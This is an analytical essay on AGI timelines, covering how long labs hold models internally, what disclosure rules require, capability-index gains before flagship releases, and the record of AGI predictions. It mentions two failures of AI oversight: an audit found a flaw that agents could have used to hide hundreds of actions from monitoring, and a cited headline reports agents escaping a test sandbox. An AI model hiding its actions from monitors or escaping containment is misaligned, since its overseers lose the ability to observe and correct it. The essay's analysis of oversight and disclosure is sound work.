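A steady rate is a poor assumption for a model built for one purpose. The model behind the mathematics manuscripts might be far ahead in mathematics and ordinary in other fields, so its lead wouldn't show that OpenAI had a generally stronger system. A model that was never meant for release, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, has no release lag to measure.

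Restricted access also makes it unclear when the lag ends. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview while most people still couldn't use it. By November 2026 the company was releasing restricted and public versions together. According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and most organisations have to pass a verification process to get it. The lag ended on 9 November for verified users, but the withheld abilities have no release date for everyone else.

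People in restricted-access programmes occasionally wait longer for a new model than the public does. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved cybersecurity specialists models with fewer restrictions, but Infobae reported that they had to use earlier versions when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

### Will laboratories keep their best models to themselves?

The lag could grow if a model becomes more valuable for doing research than as a product. Keeping the model internal would let a laboratory speed up its own work without helping its competitors. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 interviewees gave a clear answer on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, including three who thought it would depend on the company.

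OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale at a lower price than the previous Astra, though it could have kept the model for its own researchers. The company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at its "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to Infobae, OpenAI describes that level as comparable to giving every researcher a very capable engineering assistant.

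That is only moderate evidence against the interviewees' prediction, because a laboratory has less reason to keep an assistant to itself than a system that can run a research programme alone. OpenAI also wrote "first externally released", so an internal model may have reached the High level earlier.

### What an outsider could see

When a model is released, customers report its faults, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside a company produces none of this information, so the public learns what the company decides to disclose. The internal version may also be more capable in practice than any version for sale, because staff can use it with fewer restrictions and connect it to private code, other AI systems and the controls for new training runs.

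If a laboratory had a far stronger system than it had released, the most useful clue would probably be how it divided its computing power. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what share of their internal inference, the computing used to run trained models, goes to internal models. A sharp rise in that share would suggest that staff were making heavy use of a model the public didn't have. It could also result from more reinforcement learning, which requires running a model many times. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they can't see how it divides them between uses.

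Unusually fast research would be easier to notice, but outsiders may still miss it. The mathematics manuscripts revealed an unreleased model because OpenAI chose to publish them. A company that used its model to design chips or train a successor would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders might see only a run of surprisingly good products a year later. Staff reports are also limited evidence. Anthropic said its employees estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool has helped them.

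Some outsiders get to examine laboratories' unreleased models or internal systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two government institutes that test AI models, and says the American one had early access to ChatGPT Agent. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot during 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such reviewers might well notice a much stronger model, provided the company gave them access to the systems running it.

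The absence of visible signs is therefore weak evidence against a lead of a few months, but better evidence against a lead of several years. To keep such a long lead secret, a company would have to hide the work of many employees and a large amount of computing, and give up sales while competitors repeatedly overtook its public models.

### What laboratories have to disclose

Research on governing internal AI use grew quickly after *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early guide to the subject. It noted that companies tell the public what a model can do around the time of release, but that it was unclear whether they assessed internal models the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found far less information about decisions to use models internally than about decisions to release them.

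Laws passed since then cover some internal use. The table summarises how Kwon and Casper read the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What they require for internal models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports become due only when a company places the model on the market |
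| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independently verifies the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | The register covers companies, not their internal systems |
| Proposed US federal act | Officials could request code, data and model weights | No enforcement against a model that stays inside the company |

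New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. The EU act exempts a system that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, but it may be unclear whether the exemption still covers a model that writes half of a laboratory's code.

None of these duties, as Kwon and Casper describe them, would require a laboratory to tell the public on the day an internal model became much more capable. An official reading a quarterly summary might find out up to three months later. The official would also have to rely on the company's account, because the summary describes risks without including the underlying test results.

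*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues would add test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also ask how internal models differ in ability from public ones, which forecasters want to know. Companies may object that such reports would reveal their plans to competitors, so the proposal is to send sensitive details to regulators or auditors and publish only summaries.

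### What "arrive" means when models stay inside

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open AI models, recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when it becomes available as an online service, when it can be downloaded, and when a particular group can run it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened the online service on 16 July 2026, then published the downloadable version 11 days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model, so most people who can download it still can't run it themselves.

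A timeline for AGI would also include the earlier date when a system first has the ability inside a laboratory. Between that date and its release, AGI would exist without most people knowing. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year and the laboratory would wait seven months to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. At any moment before the announcement, there would be about a 3% chance that AGI already existed. With a six-week lag, the chance would be 0.6%.

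The lag can also change which event comes first. If AGI and the named model have the same lag, their release dates fall in the same order as their internal dates. But a laboratory might test AGI for longer than an ordinary product. If the extra time is d years, the chance that AGI comes first by release date is the earlier a/(a + g) multiplied by e^(−gd). With an AGI hazard (a) of 5% a year, a model hazard (g) of 40% a year and six extra months of testing, the chance falls from 11% to 9%. If the laboratory never released its AGI, the chance would be zero, even if AGI had come first internally.

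Which date to use depends on why someone is asking. A business that plans to buy AGI needs the date of public access. Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development needs the internal date, because a laboratory can immediately use the system to develop its successor. Kwon and Casper add that companies can keep adjusting an internal model without the fixed versions that customers expect. Even its engineers might not know which day it became AGI.

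## Do the largest capability gains come before the numbered flagship?

Since GPT-4, the largest capability gains have mostly come before the numbered flagship. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), models released before GPT-5 had already made about 90% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and models released before GPT-6 Astra had made at least three quarters of the gain from GPT-5 to Astra. The two largest steps in that period came from OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024. A flagship can still bring a jump, as GPT-4 did in general and Astra did on one benchmark.

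### How the index works

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. The best models then score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GPT-4 and Astra therefore have few useful tests in common, so the index has to link them through the models in between. If GPT-4 and o1 took one test, and o1 and Astra took a harder one, o1's two scores indicate how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with Astra.

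Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best fit the actual results. According to Epoch AI's overview, the method uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get a score.

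The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 nano, which scored 138.8 in one edition of the index, solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 and solved 19%. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

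A single score is an incomplete measure of capability. People easily solve visual puzzles that many models fail, but do badly on specialist science questions that the same models answer, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, so old scores shift slightly and the leading model can change. In its summer 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the 1 September edition, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7.

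### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The table uses Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026 and includes only models that set a new record. (Steps come from the unrounded scores.)

| Record-setting model | Release | Score | Added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February to June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 in four steps |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
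| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3, o3-pro | April and June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.9 in two steps |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

The record score rose by 23.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 21.3 of those points came before GPT-5. An older edition of the data puts GPT-4 at 125.8, which makes the total rise 24.2 points. In that edition, GPT-5 added 2.0 points, compared with 5.9 for o1-preview and 6.1 for o1. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and the editions differ on which of them set the record.

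The step to o1 also stands out after allowing for error. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for most scores, and o1 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the previous record holder's. The interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, which includes GPT-5's score. GPT-5 was probably better than o3-pro, but the index can't show this with much confidence.

Even more of the gain came early if capabilities are dated from when they first existed. Epoch AI's database lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model and its first test results, 117 days before releasing it. The version OpenAI released may have been somewhat different from the one it tested.

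### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Astra scored 167. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released two days earlier, scored about 165. Neither score was in the 1 September edition, so the last two steps in this table are approximate.

| Record-setting model | Release | Score | Added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
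| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | about 165 | about 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | about 2 |

On these figures, other models had accounted for about 15 of the 17 points gained before Astra came out. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives the previous record as 163, which would make Astra's gain 4 points. The 163 is closer to Fable 5's score than to Fable 5.1's, so it may date from before Epoch AI had scored the newer model. Even if 163 was the previous record, 13 of the 17 points came before Astra.

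The flagship looks more important if one counts only OpenAI's models. Before Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro was still OpenAI's best, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower, at 161.1. Astra therefore raised OpenAI's record by 5.3 points, or by 5.7 using the earlier edition's score for GPT-5.5 Pro. That is about a third of the generation's gain and OpenAI's largest single step in it, though GPT-5.2 Pro's gain over GPT-5 Pro was nearly as large, at 4.8 points.

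Astra's step was large partly because OpenAI took more than four months to improve on GPT-5.5 Pro. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, which comes to 5 points over that period. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to Fable 5, gives 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was a little above the trend but well within the range. GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly on the trend value of 150.1.

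### The same test with time horizons

METR estimates time horizons by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, o3 of 121 minutes and GPT-5 of 214 minutes.

Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure progress in doublings. The horizon doubled 5.1 times between GPT-4 and o3, and 0.8 times between o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore contributed about 14% of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, slightly more than its share on the ECI.

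After GPT-5, the time horizon kept growing without a new flagship. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times GPT-5's figure. Both models came out months before Astra.

METR calls its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough, so it can't say how much Astra or other recent models improved on Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If it had lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, GPT-5's gain over o3 would shrink from 0.8 doublings to 0.5.

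The size of the gain from one generation to the next is also uncertain. Epoch AI found in an earlier comparison that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while the January table implies about 60 times. Epoch AI also found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. By that measure, GPT-5 was nearly as big an advance on its predecessor as GPT-4 had been, though people had already seen most of the gain in o1 and o3.

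### When the flagship does bring a jump

GPT-4 was a much larger step than either of its successors, and people who expected GPT-5 to be a sudden leap were generalising from it. The best earlier model in the index, Meta's LLaMA-65B, scored 109.7, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113.0. GPT-4 scored at least 13 points higher than both. It then held the record for 352 days, and no later model has held it for more than 98. The size of the step is uncertain because the index has no scores for models from before 2023 and little data on those released in the weeks before GPT-4. But even the top of LLaMA-65B's 90% interval, 114.1, is well below the bottom of GPT-4's, 120.8.

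Astra brought a jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on whether a model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The table sets this benchmark beside two others, using OpenAI's own computer-use results, ARC Prize's standard score for Astra, and figures that Vellum, another software vendor, took from OpenAI's announcement.

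| Benchmark | What it tests | Scores before Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% | 62.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | Claude Opus 5 73.2%, Claude Fable 5 87.8% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% | 72.6% |

Intermediate models could already do most of what Astra could on FrontierMath and OSWorld. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra more than doubled the previous best score. It reached 99.9% when its harness, the software connecting the model to the games, included memory features that OpenAI designed.

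Differences in harness make comparisons difficult. MindStudio reports that changing only the harness raised the score of an earlier OpenAI model, apparently GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to about 38%. But Astra scored more than 50 percentage points higher than that model with either kind of harness.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that models with similar scores on the general index can differ widely in a particular ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are only half a point apart on the ECI, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the games.

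### Why reasoning models came outside the numbering

A laboratory can apply reinforcement learning (RL) to a model it already has, so reasoning models were ready long before the much larger pretraining run that a new whole version number originally meant. The biggest gains of the period therefore appeared in OpenAI's separate o-series.

OpenAI tried both methods after GPT-4o, which has an ECI score of 128.8. It built o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o's base model and gained about 14 points. For GPT-4.5, it used a much larger pretraining run and gained about 9 points, reaching 137.6. GPT-4.5 came out two months after o1 and had a higher GPT number than any earlier model, but it scored 5 points lower than o1. This is only a rough comparison of the methods, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data and other things.

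The Chinese company DeepSeek provides another example. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, although Epoch AI estimates that its total training compute was only about 6% greater.

Epoch AI finds that the record among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. If the slower trend had continued, the record would have reached 150 around the middle of 2027, nearly two years after GPT-5 reached it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration of about 40% in METR's data in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. Other changes in 2024 may have contributed, but the timing and the two pairs of models suggest that reasoning training was the main cause.

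General ability may have improved less than these scores suggest. RL helps most on questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. An index made of benchmarks could therefore overstate how much reasoning training improved performance on work that is harder to grade.

### Why fast progress can come in small steps

The average gain per record is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between records. At 14 points a year, with a new record about every seven weeks, each record-setting model adds about 1.9 points. If the record changed only once a year, each would add 14 points, though progress would be no faster.

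GPT-5's gain was small, as this arithmetic predicts. It scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, released 58 days earlier, a rate of almost 16 points a year. The small gain alone was therefore not a sign of a slowdown. A customer who had used only GPT-4 until August 2025 would have seen an improvement of nearly 24 points in one day.

OpenAI probably could not have made GPT-5 much more of a leap by keeping its earlier reasoning models to itself. The best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4, scored 146.9 in July 2025, so GPT-5 would still have beaten the public record by only about 3 points. However, OpenAI's rivals had learned from o1 and might have been further behind if it had never been released.

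### Which model crosses a threshold first

Suppose the level of general capability required for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere between the levels of two flagships. The chance that the second flagship is the first model to reach it then equals the share of the gain between the two that came with the second flagship itself. That share was about 10% for GPT-5. For Astra, it was between 12% and 24% counting models from all laboratories, or about 31% counting only OpenAI's.

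If the next generation follows the same pattern, and AGI arrives after GPT-6 Astra but no later than GPT-7, there is roughly a 75% to 90% chance that an intermediate or rival model reaches AGI before GPT-7. The estimate for OpenAI's models alone is about 70%. These figures don't measure how likely AGI is to arrive in that period. They also rest on only two generations, and GPT-7's share could be far larger if it follows a long gap in which nobody releases much, as GPT-4 did.

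A strict definition of AGI makes the flagship more likely to be first than these shares suggest. If a system has to match people in every important ability, when it qualifies depends on its weakest ability, much more than on the average that the ECI measures. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 would have been the first of the listed models to pass 25%, but Astra would have been the first to pass 50%. If the last missing ability improves as suddenly as ARC-AGI-3 scores did, the first model with that improvement could well be a flagship, in which case AGI and the named model would arrive together.

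## How often have claims that AGI is imminent come true?

No dated claim of imminent AGI from a laboratory or its leaders has yet come true under a demanding definition such as the one in OpenAI's charter. Of the thirteen dated claims in the table below, six were false, one is hard to judge and six are still open. This record is a good reason to discount the next announcement, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because predictions of a first-ever event always fail until it happens.

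### Which claims count

The table lists claims by laboratories, their leaders or their staff that AGI, or something comparable, would exist by a stated time. No company was trying to build AGI in the 1960s and 1970s, so for those decades the table uses claims by prominent university researchers instead. It also includes a claim Elon Musk made in 2020, three years before he founded xAI.

Laboratory leaders often make claims about AGI without giving a deadline. Futurism reported that Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, quotes him as saying that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was possible "in a few thousand days", which could mean anything from five and a half years (2,000 days) to almost 25 (9,000 days). In April 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI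 President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI", again without a date. None of these statements can be proved wrong, so counting them as successes if AGI eventually arrives would overstate how accurate the speakers were.

Claims that give only an earliest date have the same problem. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, so nothing that happens in 2026 could prove him wrong.

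| Speaker | Date of claim | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | False |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | More likely than not, someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" this century | 2000 | False |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person, in three to eight years | 1978 | False |
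| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, a model could seem like a well-educated person within two or three years | August 2026 | Unclear |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably next year and within two | April 2026 | False |
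| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AGI will probably come during Donald Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei | February 2025 | The equivalent of a country of geniuses, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman | September 2025 | He would be very surprised not to have models that do things people can't | 2030 | Open |
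| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open |
| Mark Chen | August 2026 | OpenAI is 80% of the way to AGI | None | Can't be scored |

The words "probably" and "possibly" matter here. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by a certain date should be wrong four times in ten, so one miss proves little about them. The older claims can't be excused so easily. Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made his without any such hedge, and more than 40 years after his deadline people still do most kinds of work. (Minsky disputed the quotation, which comes from a magazine article.)

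Musk made half of the false claims. In January 2026 he implicitly conceded that his two claims from 2024 had not yet come true, by giving a new date for much the same event. But in the five and a half years between July 2020 and January 2026, his deadline moved back by only one and a half to two and a half years, from July 2025 to the end of 2026, or the end of 2027 at the latest. His predicted date has therefore been getting closer, though he has also weakened the claim, from AI "vastly smarter" than humans to AI smarter than any one human.

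Amodei's 2023 claim came closest to coming true. Many people who talked with a good model for an hour in the summer of 2026 would have said it seemed well educated. But his claim was about the impression a model makes in conversation, which is a much lower standard than doing most economically valuable work.

### What OpenAI's leaders said in August 2026

The last two rows of the table come from a single interview with OpenAI's leaders, Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), which TIME published on 26 August, eight days before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Other outlets then reported the remarks slightly differently. In Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), Altman expects OpenAI to have a system that *he* considers AGI before the end of the year. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), he expects an internal system that *the company* would call AGI. Latent Space's *OpenAI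 to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) restates this as an estimate that OpenAI will *declare* AGI achieved internally by December.

A forecasting question would need to pick one of these, because their dates could be months apart.

In all three versions, OpenAI or its chief executive judges whether AGI has arrived, and Altman's standard has been flexible. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). He added that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Brockman thinks that OpenAI has reached AGI, though Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The loosest version of Altman's August claim would therefore come true if he agreed with Brockman that OpenAI has reached AGI.

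He doesn't seem to have done so yet. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) covers his appearance at an Amazon conference on 1 December, 30 days before the deadline. He predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The article mentions no announcement of AGI.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that OpenAI is "80% of the way" to AGI, by a definition close to the charter's, but gave no date. Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring such progress. The English wording of Chen's claim comes from iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026).

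Suppose one took the figure literally anyway and assumed steady progress. If OpenAI covered the first 80% between its founding in December 2015 and August 2026, the remaining 20% would take about 2.7 years, until spring 2029. If the clock started with GPT-4 in March 2023, the remaining 20% would take ten months, until July 2027. Neither date fits Altman's forecast in the same interview.

Brockman had already used the 80% figure by June, in a remark that techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) reported and mocked. He explained that the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. He apparently attributed part of the remaining 20% to deployment, not intelligence. The figure is more likely a round number meaning "most of the way" than a measurement, since a measurement would imply that OpenAI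 made no progress between June and late August, while it was preparing its most capable model.

### Rumours of hidden AGI

Rumours need a separate record because nobody is accountable for them. A chief executive who wrongly predicts when AGI will arrive may lose some credibility, but an anonymous poster loses almost nothing.

The rumour that OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be AGI came from Siqi Chen, who posts as blader (2023) and whose claim is unrelated to Mark Chen's estimate. The training date he had heard, December 2023, was wrong, since OpenAI was still struggling with Orion a year later. His claim about AGI is harder to refute because he defined AGI so loosely. He wrote that people would hotly debate whether GPT-5 was AGI, "which means it will", and told a reader that AGI was a continuum. By that standard, a model counts as AGI if people seriously argue about whether it is, and they were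 already arguing about GPT-4.

In September 2023 an account called "jimmy apples" posted that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Jorterder (2023), in *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, tried to recruit people to look into it because the account had reportedly made correct predictions before. Altman repeated the claim in a Reddit comment, then edited the comment to say he was joking. No evidence for the claim has appeared in the three years since.

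The account's past successes were weak support even if they were real. If 400 accounts each guess at three events with even odds, about 50 will get all three right by luck, and people remember those accounts. A genuine source might also know a product's release date without understanding what the research team had built.

Two months later, around the time OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, Reuters reported that some people at the company thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Q* became a project called Strawberry, which led to o1 and its unusually large gain in capability. So people inside OpenAI had noticed something important, although it wasn't AGI.

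The rumours of January 2025 also concerned reasoning models. Nolan reports that OpenAI employees had been posting teasers about them, which some fans took as a sign that the company had secretly reached AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have passed a threshold after which o4 or o5 could automate the rest of AI research, because a reasoning model's successful solutions can serve as training data for the next model.

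Altman replied on 20 January that OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Later events support the denials, since OpenAI didn't claim that GPT-5 was AGI when it released the model that August. Branwen may still have been partly right about the mechanism, because laboratories do train new models on the output of older ones, and progress after o1 was fast.

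### Targets that laboratories met, and doubts that proved wrong

Laboratories have done better with narrower goals. On 28 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying he set such goals to avoid having to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

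OpenAI says it met the first date. Latent Space reported in August 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, was describing the unreleased Astra as the research intern. According to Infobae, he said Astra could take an idea for an experiment, implement it in OpenAI's code, run it and return the results. On 6 September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

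This forecast, made almost a year ahead, was a success, with two reservations. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. Help Net Security also reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. A human intern also needs help, but a reader who heard "automated" in 2025 might reasonably have expected less human intervention.

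Altman also wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are good evidence that this came true.

Predictions about narrower targets have also missed their deadlines. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the software industry, although he later said it was true of many teams at Anthropic. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat Garry Kasparov, but in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. If Simon's 1965 claim about "any work a man can do" is wrong by the same factor, the right date is 2045. One ratio isn't enough to base a forecast on, but the chess example shows that a missed deadline doesn't prove the event will never happen.

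Sceptics also have a poor record, at least recently. In early 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table moves an object on it. Chatbots were answering questions like that correctly within about a year.

Larger groups made similar mistakes. Katja Grace and her colleagues survey researchers who have published on AI, and in 2022 the typical respondent expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on political questions, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. Some of their forecasts about the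 growth of training compute have already proved wrong.

Since about 2020, laboratory leaders have usually predicted AGI too early, while researchers and professional forecasters have underestimated particular AI abilities. Someone who relied only on the broader surveys would have avoided Musk's errors but been badly surprised by ChatGPT.

### What studies of past predictions found

The best-known study is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It draws on 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found by searching the literature from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level mental abilities. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to one median date and compared them.

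In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive contradicted each other widely and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

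The finding about experts was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reported that the published data had no column that classified people as experts. It did have a column for predictions justified by "expert authority", which describes how someone arrived at a date. That column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the study. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

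Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically on general intelligence rather than on AI more broadly.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

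The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs. The same two explanations apply to today's laboratory leaders, who are a very similar group.

Selection also affects which predictions get recorded. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count that survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as a single person's bold claim. The table of claims above is strongly biased in this way because it leaves out everyone who said AGI was far away.

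AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) tried to measure the bias. It estimated that volunteering a prediction, instead of answering a survey, makes the median less than ten years earlier, and that belonging to an optimistic group shifts it by around two decades. These are guesses about long-range forecasts, so adding 20 years to a statement about next December would make no sense, particularly when the speaker has already seen the system. AI Impacts also noticed that predictors often had different events in mind. The researcher Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs as well as people, while Pei Wang, another researcher, was thinking of machines that process information by roughly the same principles as humans.

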